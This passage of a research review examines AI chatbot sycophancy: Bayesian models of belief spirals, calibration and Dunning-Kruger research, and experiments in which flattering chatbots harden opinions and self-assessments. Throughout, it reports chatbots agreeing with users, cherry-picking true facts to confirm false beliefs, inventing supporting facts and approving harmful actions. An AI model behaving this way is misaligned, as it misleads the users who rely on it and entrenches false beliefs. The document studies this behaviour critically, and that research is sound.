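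If she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, she treats a report that points to danger as 1.5 times as likely when vaccines are dangerous as when they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each such report therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each report that points to safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, one report of danger raises her belief to 60%, eleven raise it to 98.9%, and a twelfth raises it past 99%, or odds of about 130 to 1.

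As she grows surer of the false opinion, she states it more often, which gives a sycophantic chatbot more chances to confirm it. At 60% confidence she states it in six rounds out of ten, and at 90% in nine.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of *π*. The impartial chatbot almost never caused a catastrophic spiral. The rate rose with *π* and reached one half when every reply was sycophantic. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model over 50 rounds and found rates of 44.5% when *π* was 0.8 and 50.6% when it was 1. The rate reaches only about half because a user who starts undecided is equally likely to lean towards the truth or away from it at first. Users who lean towards the truth become just as certain as those who lean away from it, with no better evidence.

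False statements alone explain only part of this. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every level of *π* above zero.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

A chatbot limited to true statements can still choose which ones to report. Suppose every reply is sycophantic. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her if at least one of its two facts points that way, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would support her only 40% of the time. So if she is already sure that vaccines are dangerous, most of the true statements she hears will confirm her belief.

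An undecided user is better off. Half the time she says that vaccines are safe, and the chatbot then reports a fact pointing to danger only if both facts do, which has a 16% chance. Overall, 40% of the reports she hears point to danger, so she tends to move towards the truth. She tends to move towards the false belief only once she is about 71% sure of it, which takes three net confirmations starting from even odds, or just one if the chatbot can invent facts.

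Following the odds through the model gives the share of unwarned users who would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic (*π*) | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

A limit of 100 rounds would somewhat lower the figures for the truthful chatbot. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show the same pattern. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals, but spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

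Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She first treats every value of *π* as equally likely, then estimates *π* and the truth about vaccines together. If the chatbot agrees with whatever she says, she concludes that *π* is high and gives its replies little weight. In Konigsberg's rerun, fewer than 0.2% of warned users spiralled at any level of sycophancy.

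In the larger simulations, which could detect smaller differences, warned users still spiralled more often than they would with an impartial chatbot when *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the agreement is so consistent that the user soon recognises it. At moderate levels, a run of agreement might also mean that the chatbot is honest and she is right. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge facing a prosecutor who can win more convictions by selecting the evidence, even if the judge knows exactly how the selection works.

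When the remedies were combined, a warned user spiraled more often with a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts than with one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting true facts leaves fewer signs of sycophancy for the user to detect.

A warned user understands the chatbot's strategy correctly, so her beliefs are well calibrated. When she becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most about 1% of the time. Her rate of catastrophic spirals, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, therefore can't exceed about 1%. This limit doesn't protect the unwarned user. She updates her beliefs as an ideal Bayesian would, but she starts out completely certain that the chatbot is impartial, so no amount of agreement can make her doubt it.

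Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users. That is true, but warned users in real life may reason much less well than those in the model. In two widely reported cases, men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and kept spiralling anyway. By contrast, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers a rival model in which users who expect sycophancy discount it.

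Konigsberg also extends the model to a ten-round conversation that the user later has with a friend who trusts her. If *π* was 0.8, the friend's average belief in the truth ends up 9.8 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been impartial, and still 9.4 points lower if the user was warned. Konigsberg concludes that warned users protect themselves but not others, because their bias sounds moderate and is hard to notice.

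However, this explanation doesn't fit the model, because the friend in it can't discount a speaker who sounds extreme. A simpler explanation is that the warned user learns little from a very sycophantic chatbot. Her belief stays near 50%, so she has little to pass on, whereas a user with an impartial chatbot would have learned the truth and shared it. On this reading, the friend mostly misses useful evidence rather than adopting a delusion.

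### How far the assumptions matter

Chandra and colleagues start every user at 50% confidence in an idea, but some people in reported cases came to believe strange things, such as that they were trapped in a false universe. A user who gave that idea one chance in a thousand would need 29 net confirmations to become 99% sure. She would also state it in only about one round in a thousand, so the chatbot would spend nearly all its time confirming her belief that the universe is real. The model therefore better explains how people become certain of something they already half believe than how they start to believe a strange idea. But people also raise ideas they don't believe, and a chatbot that treats "what if?" as an opinion could start the process much earlier.

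The right value of *π* is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50–70%, citing tests of chatbots by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, those tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but the chatbots changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The lower figure may be a better estimate of *π*, since the sycophantic chatbot in the model can invent support for a falsehood. At a *π* of 0.15, about 6% of unwarned users would eventually spiral, compared with 31% at 0.5.

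The simulated user also keeps asking for up to 100 rounds and gets a new piece of evidence each time. A real chatbot is likely to repeat itself on a single topic, and an ideal reasoner would count a repeated argument only once. Real users can stop after three replies or ask a neutral question that gives the chatbot no opinion to agree with.

Perhaps the strongest assumption is that the chatbot is her only adviser. Suppose she is nearly certain of the falsehood and every reply confirms it. If an honest source also gives her facts that are as weak as the chatbot's, it takes five on average to offset one flattering reply, because two of the five will point the wrong way and cancel two of the others. Stronger evidence works faster. If a doctor whom she knows to be right nine times out of ten tells her that vaccines are safe, that one answer divides her odds on the falsehood by nine and cancels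 more than five flattering replies.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, study the effect of evidence with a different model, in which belief changes continuously. The strength of the feedback, *a*, is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much she likes being flattered. Below a threshold, her scepticism keeps her belief near where it would have been anyway. Above it, there are two stable beliefs, one true and one false, and weak evidence can't move her permanently from one to the other. Strong enough evidence removes the false stable belief, and she switches to the true one. For a user with no initial leaning, raising *a* from 1.5 times the threshold to twice nearly triples the evidence needed. Cherry-picked facts act as additional feedback in this model, so good sources help less when the chatbot decides which of them she sees.

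*Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) kept the simulated Bayesian user but replaced the simulated chatbot with OpenAI's GPT-4o, set up to be highly sycophantic. Without a safeguard, every conversation ended in a spiral. A safeguard that returned the user to an earlier, less certain belief whenever she seemed to resist correction reduced the rate to 16.5%. This safeguard can't be used on real people, because nobody can reset their beliefs.

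The chatbot's willingness to agree may also change during a conversation, whereas Chandra and colleagues hold *π* fixed. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in each increased paranoia in the other. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the chat logs of 19 real users who had shown delusional thinking, and the results also favoured influence in both directions.

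## Tests of how well people judge their own knowledge

In the models of feeds and chatbots, users who can foresee how a system will affect them mostly escape harm. That takes self-knowledge, which psychologists have tested in real people. Most people are poor judges of how they rank against others. It is much less clear that the least skilled are the worst judges, or that misjudging oneself makes a person easier to manipulate.

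### How researchers measure calibration

Researchers measure calibration by asking a person many questions with known answers and having her state how sure she is of each answer. For example, she might sort 100 headlines into real and invented, and rate her confidence in each choice at one of three levels.

| Her stated confidence | Headlines | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
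| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 100% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

Suppose someone is judging headlines. She is right 60% of the time when she is 60% sure, which is perfect calibration at that level, but she is wrong one time in four when she is certain. Her average confidence is 76% and her accuracy is 65%, so she is overconfident by 11 percentage points. The averages alone can mislead, because someone who is underconfident about easy headlines and overconfident about hard ones might have an average confidence that matches her accuracy. Researchers therefore also compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence.

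Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that the woman was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Her AUC is 0.56. Confidence unrelated to accuracy would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A person can be well calibrated and still be bad at telling which of her answers are right. Someone who says she is 65% sure about every headline and gets 65% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use her confidence to decide which headlines to check. A voter with forty figures and time to verify only three needs to know which of her judgments are least reliable more than she needs her confidence to be accurate on average.

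### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about self-judgement is that the least competent people are also the least aware of their incompetence. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) argued that doing a task well and noticing that one has done it badly often take the same skills. For example, a person who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't tell when she breaks them.

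In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested whether people who lack a skill overestimate how good they are at it. In one study, 65 Cornell undergraduates rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average, meaning that they did better than 12% of the group, but they put themselves at the 58th. In three more studies, Cornell students took tests with definite right answers and estimated how their scores would rank.

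| Test | Students | Lowest quarter: actual and estimated percentile | Highest quarter: actual and estimated percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 45 | 12 and 62 | 86 and 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 and 61 | 89 and 70 |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13 and 53 | 90 and 79 |

The lowest scorers misjudged both their own answers and their classmates. On average, they thought they had solved 5.5 of the ten card puzzles, but they had solved 0.3.

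Several weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back the students who had scored in the lowest and highest quarters to mark five classmates' papers. The low scorers' marks followed the real scores less closely, with an average correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.66 for the high scorers. The low scorers didn't lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work. The high scorers raised theirs, apparently because they had assumed that everyone found the test as easy as they did.

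Kruger and Dunning's most persuasive evidence comes from giving half the students a short training packet on how to solve card puzzles they had already attempted. All the students then reviewed their own answers. In the lowest-scoring quarter, the 19 students who had the training lowered their average estimate of how many they had got right from 5.3 to 1.0, while the 18 who did an unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The training came too late to change anyone's score, so it must have helped students recognise mistakes they had missed. But these groups were very small, and the training more or less taught students how to mark that particular test.

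### How the same graph can arise by arithmetic

Critics have argued since 2002 that two common effects would produce this pattern even if low scorers were no worse than others at judging their own performance. One is the better-than-average effect, people's general tendency to rate themselves above the middle. The other is regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measurement tend to be less extreme on another that is only loosely related to it.

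The table below applies these facts to imaginary test-takers. In the "no insight" case, self-ratings are unrelated to skill and average 65 in every group. In the "slight insight" case, self-ratings rise two places for every ten places in true rank.

| Quarter of test-takers | Actual percentile | Self-rating, no insight | Error | Self-rating, slight insight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
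| Second lowest | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Second highest | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

The "slight insight" figures look much like the grammar results, even though everyone in the example follows the same rule and low scorers know as much about themselves as high scorers do. Scientific American points out that ranking exaggerates the contrast, because people in the lowest quarter outscore only 12.5% of people on average, whatever the test.

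Kruger and Dunning foresaw part of this objection. They replied that regression alone would make the highest scorers as wrong as the lowest, whereas the lowest were nearly four times as far off. This rules out regression alone as the explanation, but not regression combined with the better-than-average effect. In the "no insight" case, the lowest quarter is off by 52.5 places and the highest by 22.5.

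Luck on a test can make people who judge their skill accurately seem overconfident or underconfident. If everyone who takes a 20-question test has enough skill to get 13 right on average, and knows it, some will still score 10 and others 16 by chance. Those who score 10 will seem to have overestimated themselves by three questions, and those who score 16 will seem to have underestimated themselves by three.

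Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that the limits of the grading scale also help produce the effect. A student who is going to score 97 out of 100 can guess 20 points too low but not 20 points too high. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their exam grades halfway through the exam and gave a bonus point for predictions within three points of the actual grade. They modelled each prediction as the actual grade plus random error, with adjustments near 0 and 100. The model reproduced the familiar Dunning–Kruger curve, and they concluded that the effect "does not reflect human nature".

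This goes too far. With random errors of about the size the students actually made (a standard deviation of 13 points), the model's curve matched the weaker students but not the stronger ones. The model needed errors of about 30 points to match everyone closely. Also, the "random error" in the model is each student's mistake in judging their own work, which is what psychologists wanted to explain.

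### What survives the criticism

Researchers can remove the influence of luck by measuring skill separately. In the example where everyone has a skill of 13, they could sort people by one test and compare their self-ratings with a second. The illusion would disappear because the lucky and the unlucky would both average 13 on the second test. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip similarly sorted students by their grades in earlier courses. The effect shrank somewhat but "survived quite well", according to a reply in The Psychologist by one of its originators.

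Other tests have produced conflicting results. Jansen and colleagues repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people and found the same pattern. Gignac and Zajenkowski found in 2020 that people mispredicted their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level of intelligence. That would mean low scorers are not unusual in this respect, but Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, challenges the result. Researchers also disagree about what a study by McIntosh and colleagues found. Magnus and Peresetsky cite it as evidence against poor insight as the explanation for the overestimates, while a team studying news judgement cites it as evidence that poor insight, general bias and statistical artefact all contribute.

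The lesson on card puzzles is also still some evidence of a real difference in insight, since neither luck nor the better-than-average effect explains why it changed students' estimates. A fair reading is that unskilled people probably do have somewhat less insight, but the famous graph greatly exaggerates the difference.

Two undisputed findings may matter more for understanding manipulation. People tend to think they rank above average, and their self-ratings are only loosely related to their skill. Someone deciding whether to trust her own judgement therefore learns little from how good she thinks it is.

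### Confidence in spotting false news

Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, measured how well people judge their own ability to recognise false news. They surveyed 8,285 Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. Respondents saw 12 headlines laid out as on Facebook, eight from mainstream outlets and four that fact-checkers had found to be false, and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. Their score was their average rating for the mainstream headlines minus their average for the false ones, so a person couldn't score well by believing everything or doubting everything. Respondents then ranked their ability to recognise made-up news against that of other Americans.

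About 90% of these Americans rated themselves above average. Three in four overrated their rank, and the average self-rating was 22 percentiles too high. The least accurate quarter placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile, and the most accurate quarter at about the 74th. Self-ratings and scores had a correlation of only about 0.1, which is close to the "no insight" case.

The better-than-average effect accounts for much of the "three in four" figure. If every respondent had given the average answer, the 69th percentile, about 68% of them would have overrated themselves, so the figure is not a count of people with some unusual failing. The finding is still a concern, because a public that can't tell its good judges from its bad ones is a problem whatever the cause.

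Lyons and colleagues also had records of the websites that 2,547 respondents visited. In the first of the two surveys, 6.5% visited at least one site known for false news. People at the 95th percentile of overconfidence were about six percentage points more likely to do so than people at the 5th. The smaller second survey showed no significant relationship, but the combined data did. Overconfident people were no more likely to visit mainstream news sites, so they weren't just reading more news of every kind.

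They also said they would be more willing to like or share the false headlines, especially those that suited their politics. When asked about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, they were worse at telling true claims from false ones, though they didn't believe the false claims significantly more than others did.

The way the study measured overconfidence makes these results hard to interpret. Lyons and colleagues subtracted each person's actual percentile rank from their self-rating. If two people both put themselves at the 70th percentile, but one ranks at the 20th and the other at the 90th, the first counts as overconfident by 50 points and the second as underconfident by 20, although they gave the same answer. If the first person visits more dubious sites, it may be only because they don't recognise them as dubious. The problem is worse for the sharing results, because the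 researchers asked about sharing the same headlines they had used to measure ability. Someone who mistakes a false headline for a true one scores lower and may well want to share it too.

Lyons and colleagues tried to separate the effects of self-rating and ability. Among people of equal ability, those who rated themselves more highly were more willing to share false stories, but they were no worse at preferring true stories to false ones when choosing what to share. The link between self-rating and visits to untrustworthy sites became weaker and depended on the method. When the researchers included both self-rating and ability in the same model, only ability significantly predicted visits. They caution that two survey questions measure self-rating less precisely than 12 headlines measure ability, which would make self-rating look less important than it is. This caution is reasonable, but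 the separate role of overconfidence remains unproven.

Older Americans see more false news than younger ones, but in this study they weren't more overconfident. Something other than overconfidence must explain at least that difference.

### The feeling of being immune

Many people think manipulation happens to other people. Lyons and colleagues note that Americans think false news causes widespread confusion, yet relatively few report having seen or shared any. They compare overconfidence to a sense of invulnerability, in which people who believe they have mastered a danger see little need for precautions. For example, someone who is sure they can spot a fake story may not check who published it.

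Research that Lyons and colleagues cite found that many people with false political beliefs are partly aware that they don't really know, and that these people are more likely to change their minds when corrected than people who are confidently wrong. Epistemic manipulation can therefore do harm just by making people more confident in false beliefs they already hold. If a chatbot takes someone from 60% to 95% sure of a mistaken belief, a correction is less likely to change her mind.

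### Judging one's own work with a chatbot's help

People who use a chatbot have to judge how well they and the software did together. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 Americans 20 logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) on the same screen. Participants had to consult it at least once for each question. On average, they got 13.0 right but believed they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no help averaged 9.5.

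Their second experiment included its own unaided group and promised a small payment for accurate estimates.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without ChatGPT (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUC of confidence in each answer | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In a direct comparison, people overestimated their scores by almost four questions with or without ChatGPT, and the offer of payment didn't eliminate the overestimation in either group. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 questions and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5, so the gap between performance and self-assessment did not widen. Aalto University nevertheless announced the research under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, and *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of this literature, describes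 the gap as widening with AI.

The second experiment is a better guide to whether AI worsens self-assessment, because the first compared AI users with an unaided sample from a different study, whose participants answered a differently worded question. Fernandes and colleagues estimated a general bias about twice as large in the first experiment as in that earlier sample, which suggested that AI made self-assessment worse.

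By another measure, the ChatGPT users overestimated their accuracy less. Both groups rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. A rough calculation from the reported averages gives a mean confidence of about 85 for the ChatGPT users, who answered 67% correctly, and about 75 for the unaided group, who answered 49% correctly. The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore about 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without it. These gaps are only suggestive, because the scale ran from "unsure" to "certain" and participants may not have read it as a percentage.

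The two groups may still have been wrong about different things. Participants in the first experiment thought that ChatGPT on its own would get nearly 18 questions right, although a few impossible answers above 20 must have raised that average. It averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Much of the participants' apparent overconfidence in themselves may therefore have been overconfidence in ChatGPT. Nearly 59% of them described relying heavily on it, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. On average, they would have done very slightly better by copying its answer every time.

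The result is also dated. GPT-4o got about two-thirds of the questions right, but a leading model of late 2026 would probably get nearly all of them right. If so, a user who still guessed that she had scored 17 out of 20 with its help would be underestimating her score.

### Why the skill gradient flattened

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. They mean something more specific than it sounds. In their statistical model, a person with skill *θ* gets a share Φ(*θ*) of the questions right and believes that she got this share right:

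Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The bias *b* raises everyone's estimate, and the noise *σ* controls how much estimates depend on skill. If *σ* is 1, estimates follow skill, apart from the bias. If *σ* is larger, estimates bunch together, and the least skilled overestimate themselves the most.

In the first experiment, the model's estimate of *σ* was 1.78 for people working alone and 1.01 for people using ChatGPT. In the second, the estimates were 1.53 and 1.13, the latter not clearly different from 1. The second experiment's values of *b* were 0.75 without ChatGPT and 0.63 with it. With these values, the formula gives a flatter gradient for people using ChatGPT.

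| Person's skill | Overestimate without ChatGPT | Overestimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to get about 6 of 20 right | 5.1 questions | 4.7 questions |
| Enough to get about 17 of 20 right | 0.7 questions | 1.7 questions |

The weaker person still overestimates by more in both cases, partly because estimates are capped at 20 right answers, which leaves the stronger person less room to overestimate. The raw scores follow the same pattern. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring quarter of ChatGPT users overestimated by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring quarter by 1.7.

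ChatGPT had also removed most of the differences in skill that people might have noticed. Everyone in the second-lowest quarter got 14 questions right, and everyone in the highest got 16. When a score depends mainly on ChatGPT, a two-question difference is weak evidence of the user's own ability, so users can hardly be blamed for not knowing which group they are in. Fernandes and colleagues accept that their participants may have become equally skilled and equally unaware, which would not mean they had become better at judging themselves.

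### Overestimation is not universal

On some tests, people predict their scores almost exactly or guess too low. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants underestimated their scores on a six-question final test by an average of half a question to one question. The error was similar whether or not they had worked with an AI assistant. Kruger and Dunning's students predicted an average of 13.3 on the logic questions and got 12.9. The economics students in Moscow predicted an average grade of 38.6 and got 39.8.

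These results suggest that overestimation depends a good deal on the task, so it is risky to generalise about AI from one set of law school questions. The wider literature doesn't yet provide enough evidence to do so either. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers reporting harm, of which only 21 dealt with AI. Most of the AI research relied on self-reports, which are a weak way to find out whether a chatbot has dulled people's judgement, because people need good judgement of themselves to answer accurately.

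### How confidence passes from a chatbot to its user

A chatbot's manner can affect people's confidence in its answers even when its accuracy stays the same. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read a language model's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC. This is a small example of manipulation by overwhelming people, since longer explanations give readers more to check, and readers apparently take the length as a reason not to check.

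Koch suggests that readers may also overrate their own understanding, because following a fluent explanation feels much like understanding the subject. That is plausible, but the experiment he cites measured readers' confidence in the chatbot's answers, not in their own knowledge.

A randomised experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch also reviews, did measure people's confidence in themselves, which moved towards the level an AI system expressed and stayed there after the system was no longer involved. Telling people straight away whether they were right reduced the effect without removing it. Flattery can also raise users' opinions of themselves, but in this experiment the system only had to express confidence in its own answers.

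Good results with a chatbot can also hide a lack of skill. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, those who practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice and 17% worse in a later test without the tutor. A student who judged her ability by her practice scores would have overestimated it. A version of the tutor designed to protect learning avoided most of the drop in test scores.

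### Whether overconfidence makes people easier to manipulate

At least three explanations fit the results of the news survey. Overconfident people may take fewer precautions and so run into more false news. People who are bad at recognising false news may visit more dubious sites and also fail to notice their weakness, in which case overconfidence isn't what exposes them to false news. Or reading a lot of false news may itself make people overconfident, since familiar claims feel true and nobody on those sites tells readers they have been fooled. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They suggest telling randomly chosen people their real rank and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

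The experiments on self-judgement also don't establish whether overconfidence itself causes people to be misled. Kruger and Dunning's lesson changed skill and confidence together, so the effect of confidence can't be separated from that of skill. Li and colleagues changed people's confidence, but then measured their confidence, not their belief in falsehoods. For now, the evidence that poor ability causes people to be misled is stronger than the evidence that overconfidence is a separate cause.

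In some situations overconfidence may protect people. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju had 249 people solve logic problems with advice from an AI system. Those who overrated their own ability tended to reject advice that they should have taken. They scored lower because the advice was useful, but the same stubbornness would have helped if the system had been trying to mislead them. A survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, also in Koch's review, found that people who trusted AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities did more to check and steer its output. The survey can't show which came first, and confidence isn't the same as overconfidence, but the result is evidence against treating all self-assurance as a weakness.

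The danger of overconfidence probably depends on whether the system contradicts the user. An overconfident user can dismiss a chatbot that says they are wrong. If it says they are right, their confidence gives them no reason to resist, and they may take the agreement as further evidence of their good judgement. The studies of AI advice tested how people respond to help with logic problems, so they don't show whether this happens.

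Experts are safer in one respect because they can check more of what they read. Kruger and Dunning expected people to judge their own ability better as their skill grew in subjects such as grammar and logic, where doing well depends mostly on knowing the rules. Lyons and colleagues found less overconfidence among people who knew more about politics. But expertise doesn't make people modest about how they rank among their peers. Magnus and Peresetsky mention surveys in which 94% of college professors rated their work above average and 42% of engineers placed theirs in the top 5%.

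Knowing about AI seems to offer little protection against overconfidence. In both experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2, so claimed knowledge accounted for only about 4% of the differences in how much people overestimated. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who exaggerate their knowledge of AI may exaggerate their test scores too. Someone can understand how a chatbot works without knowing whether its answer to a particular question is right. A doctor can catch its mistakes about her own specialty, but on tax law she has to rely on it much as anyone else would.

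## Experiments with flattering chatbots

Several randomised experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how people are affected by a chatbot that agrees with them. Chatbots told to agree left people surer of themselves than chatbots told to disagree, but that comparison can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disagreement. When researchers compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, the people who used the chatbot moved away from their initial leanings.

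### How often chatbots side with their users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots are more agreeable than human advisers by giving 11 models prompts from three collections. One held 3,027 requests for everyday advice. Another held 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" where other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The last held 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model then judged whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

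The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* likewise says that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the reader's view. But the figure is a difference in percentage points. On the everyday questions, humans approved 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%, which is more than twice as often. A rate 49% higher than the human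 one would have been 58%. The models also approved of 51% of the actions in the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, so Cheng and colleagues apparently counted human approval as zero for the Reddit posts and the harmful actions.

The zero for the Reddit posts comes from how the researchers chose them. They took only posts that the community had condemned, though individual commenters would sometimes have sided with the poster. Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds against other baselines, including the judgements of paid online workers.

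The percentages also leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a side on only 885 of the everyday questions and 1,432 of the harmful statements. A 47% approval rate among those 1,432 replies means that a typical model explicitly approved of roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements, which is still too many but far fewer than half.

These models are now old. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. They wrote 60 opening messages in which a user describes a decision and says which way they are leaning, then counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each model's first reply. Every model gave more arguments for it than against it. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. However, they didn't compare the models with human advisers or test whether the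 models give way later in a conversation.

### Quarrels with other people

In three further experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested how agreement affects people who have fallen out with someone. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma taken from Reddit, then read a reply that either approved of their actions or criticised them. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with an agreeable or a critical chatbot. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

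| Experiment | People | Effect on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects are the differences between people who got an agreeable reply and people who got a critical one. Neither the tone nor the label changed them significantly, although people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the explanation.

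The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no comparison group that received neutral advice or none at all. A chatbot that tells someone they behaved badly will probably lower their opinion of their behaviour, so some of each difference may come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that when they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval.

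For the imagined dilemmas, the researchers also picked unusual cases, in which GPT-4o had taken the user's side against the verdict on Reddit. The live chat is closer to ordinary use because its agreeable chatbot, though instructed to agree, approved of users' actions about as often as leading products do. But no one knows who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been right, and becoming surer of it would not harm them.

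### Political opinions and self-image

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, a second with one told to question them, and a third with one given no added instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

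*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group, and Rathje and colleagues state in their abstract that such chatbots also lowered certainty. GPT-4o without instructions didn't significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann write more cautiously that chatbots instructed to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted the attitudes people reported.

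The third experiment tested whether people's views harden because a chatbot validates them or because it gives them one-sided facts. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only agreed or disagreed. Among the chatbots that supplied facts, the agreeable ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. Among those that gave no facts, agreement and disagreement had similar effects on attitudes. However, validation was what made people enjoy the conversation.

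This evidence suggests that selective facts harden political views more than praise does. Simulations of a chatbot that told only the truth, but chose which truths to tell, supported this conclusion. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in decisions about money and other matters. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's final choices better than the chatbot's general agreement did, and flattering language was the weakest predictor.

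Flattery may have a greater effect on people's opinions of themselves. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots increased overplacement, the tendency to rate oneself above average, on traits such as intelligence and empathy after only a short conversation about public policy. Participants regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

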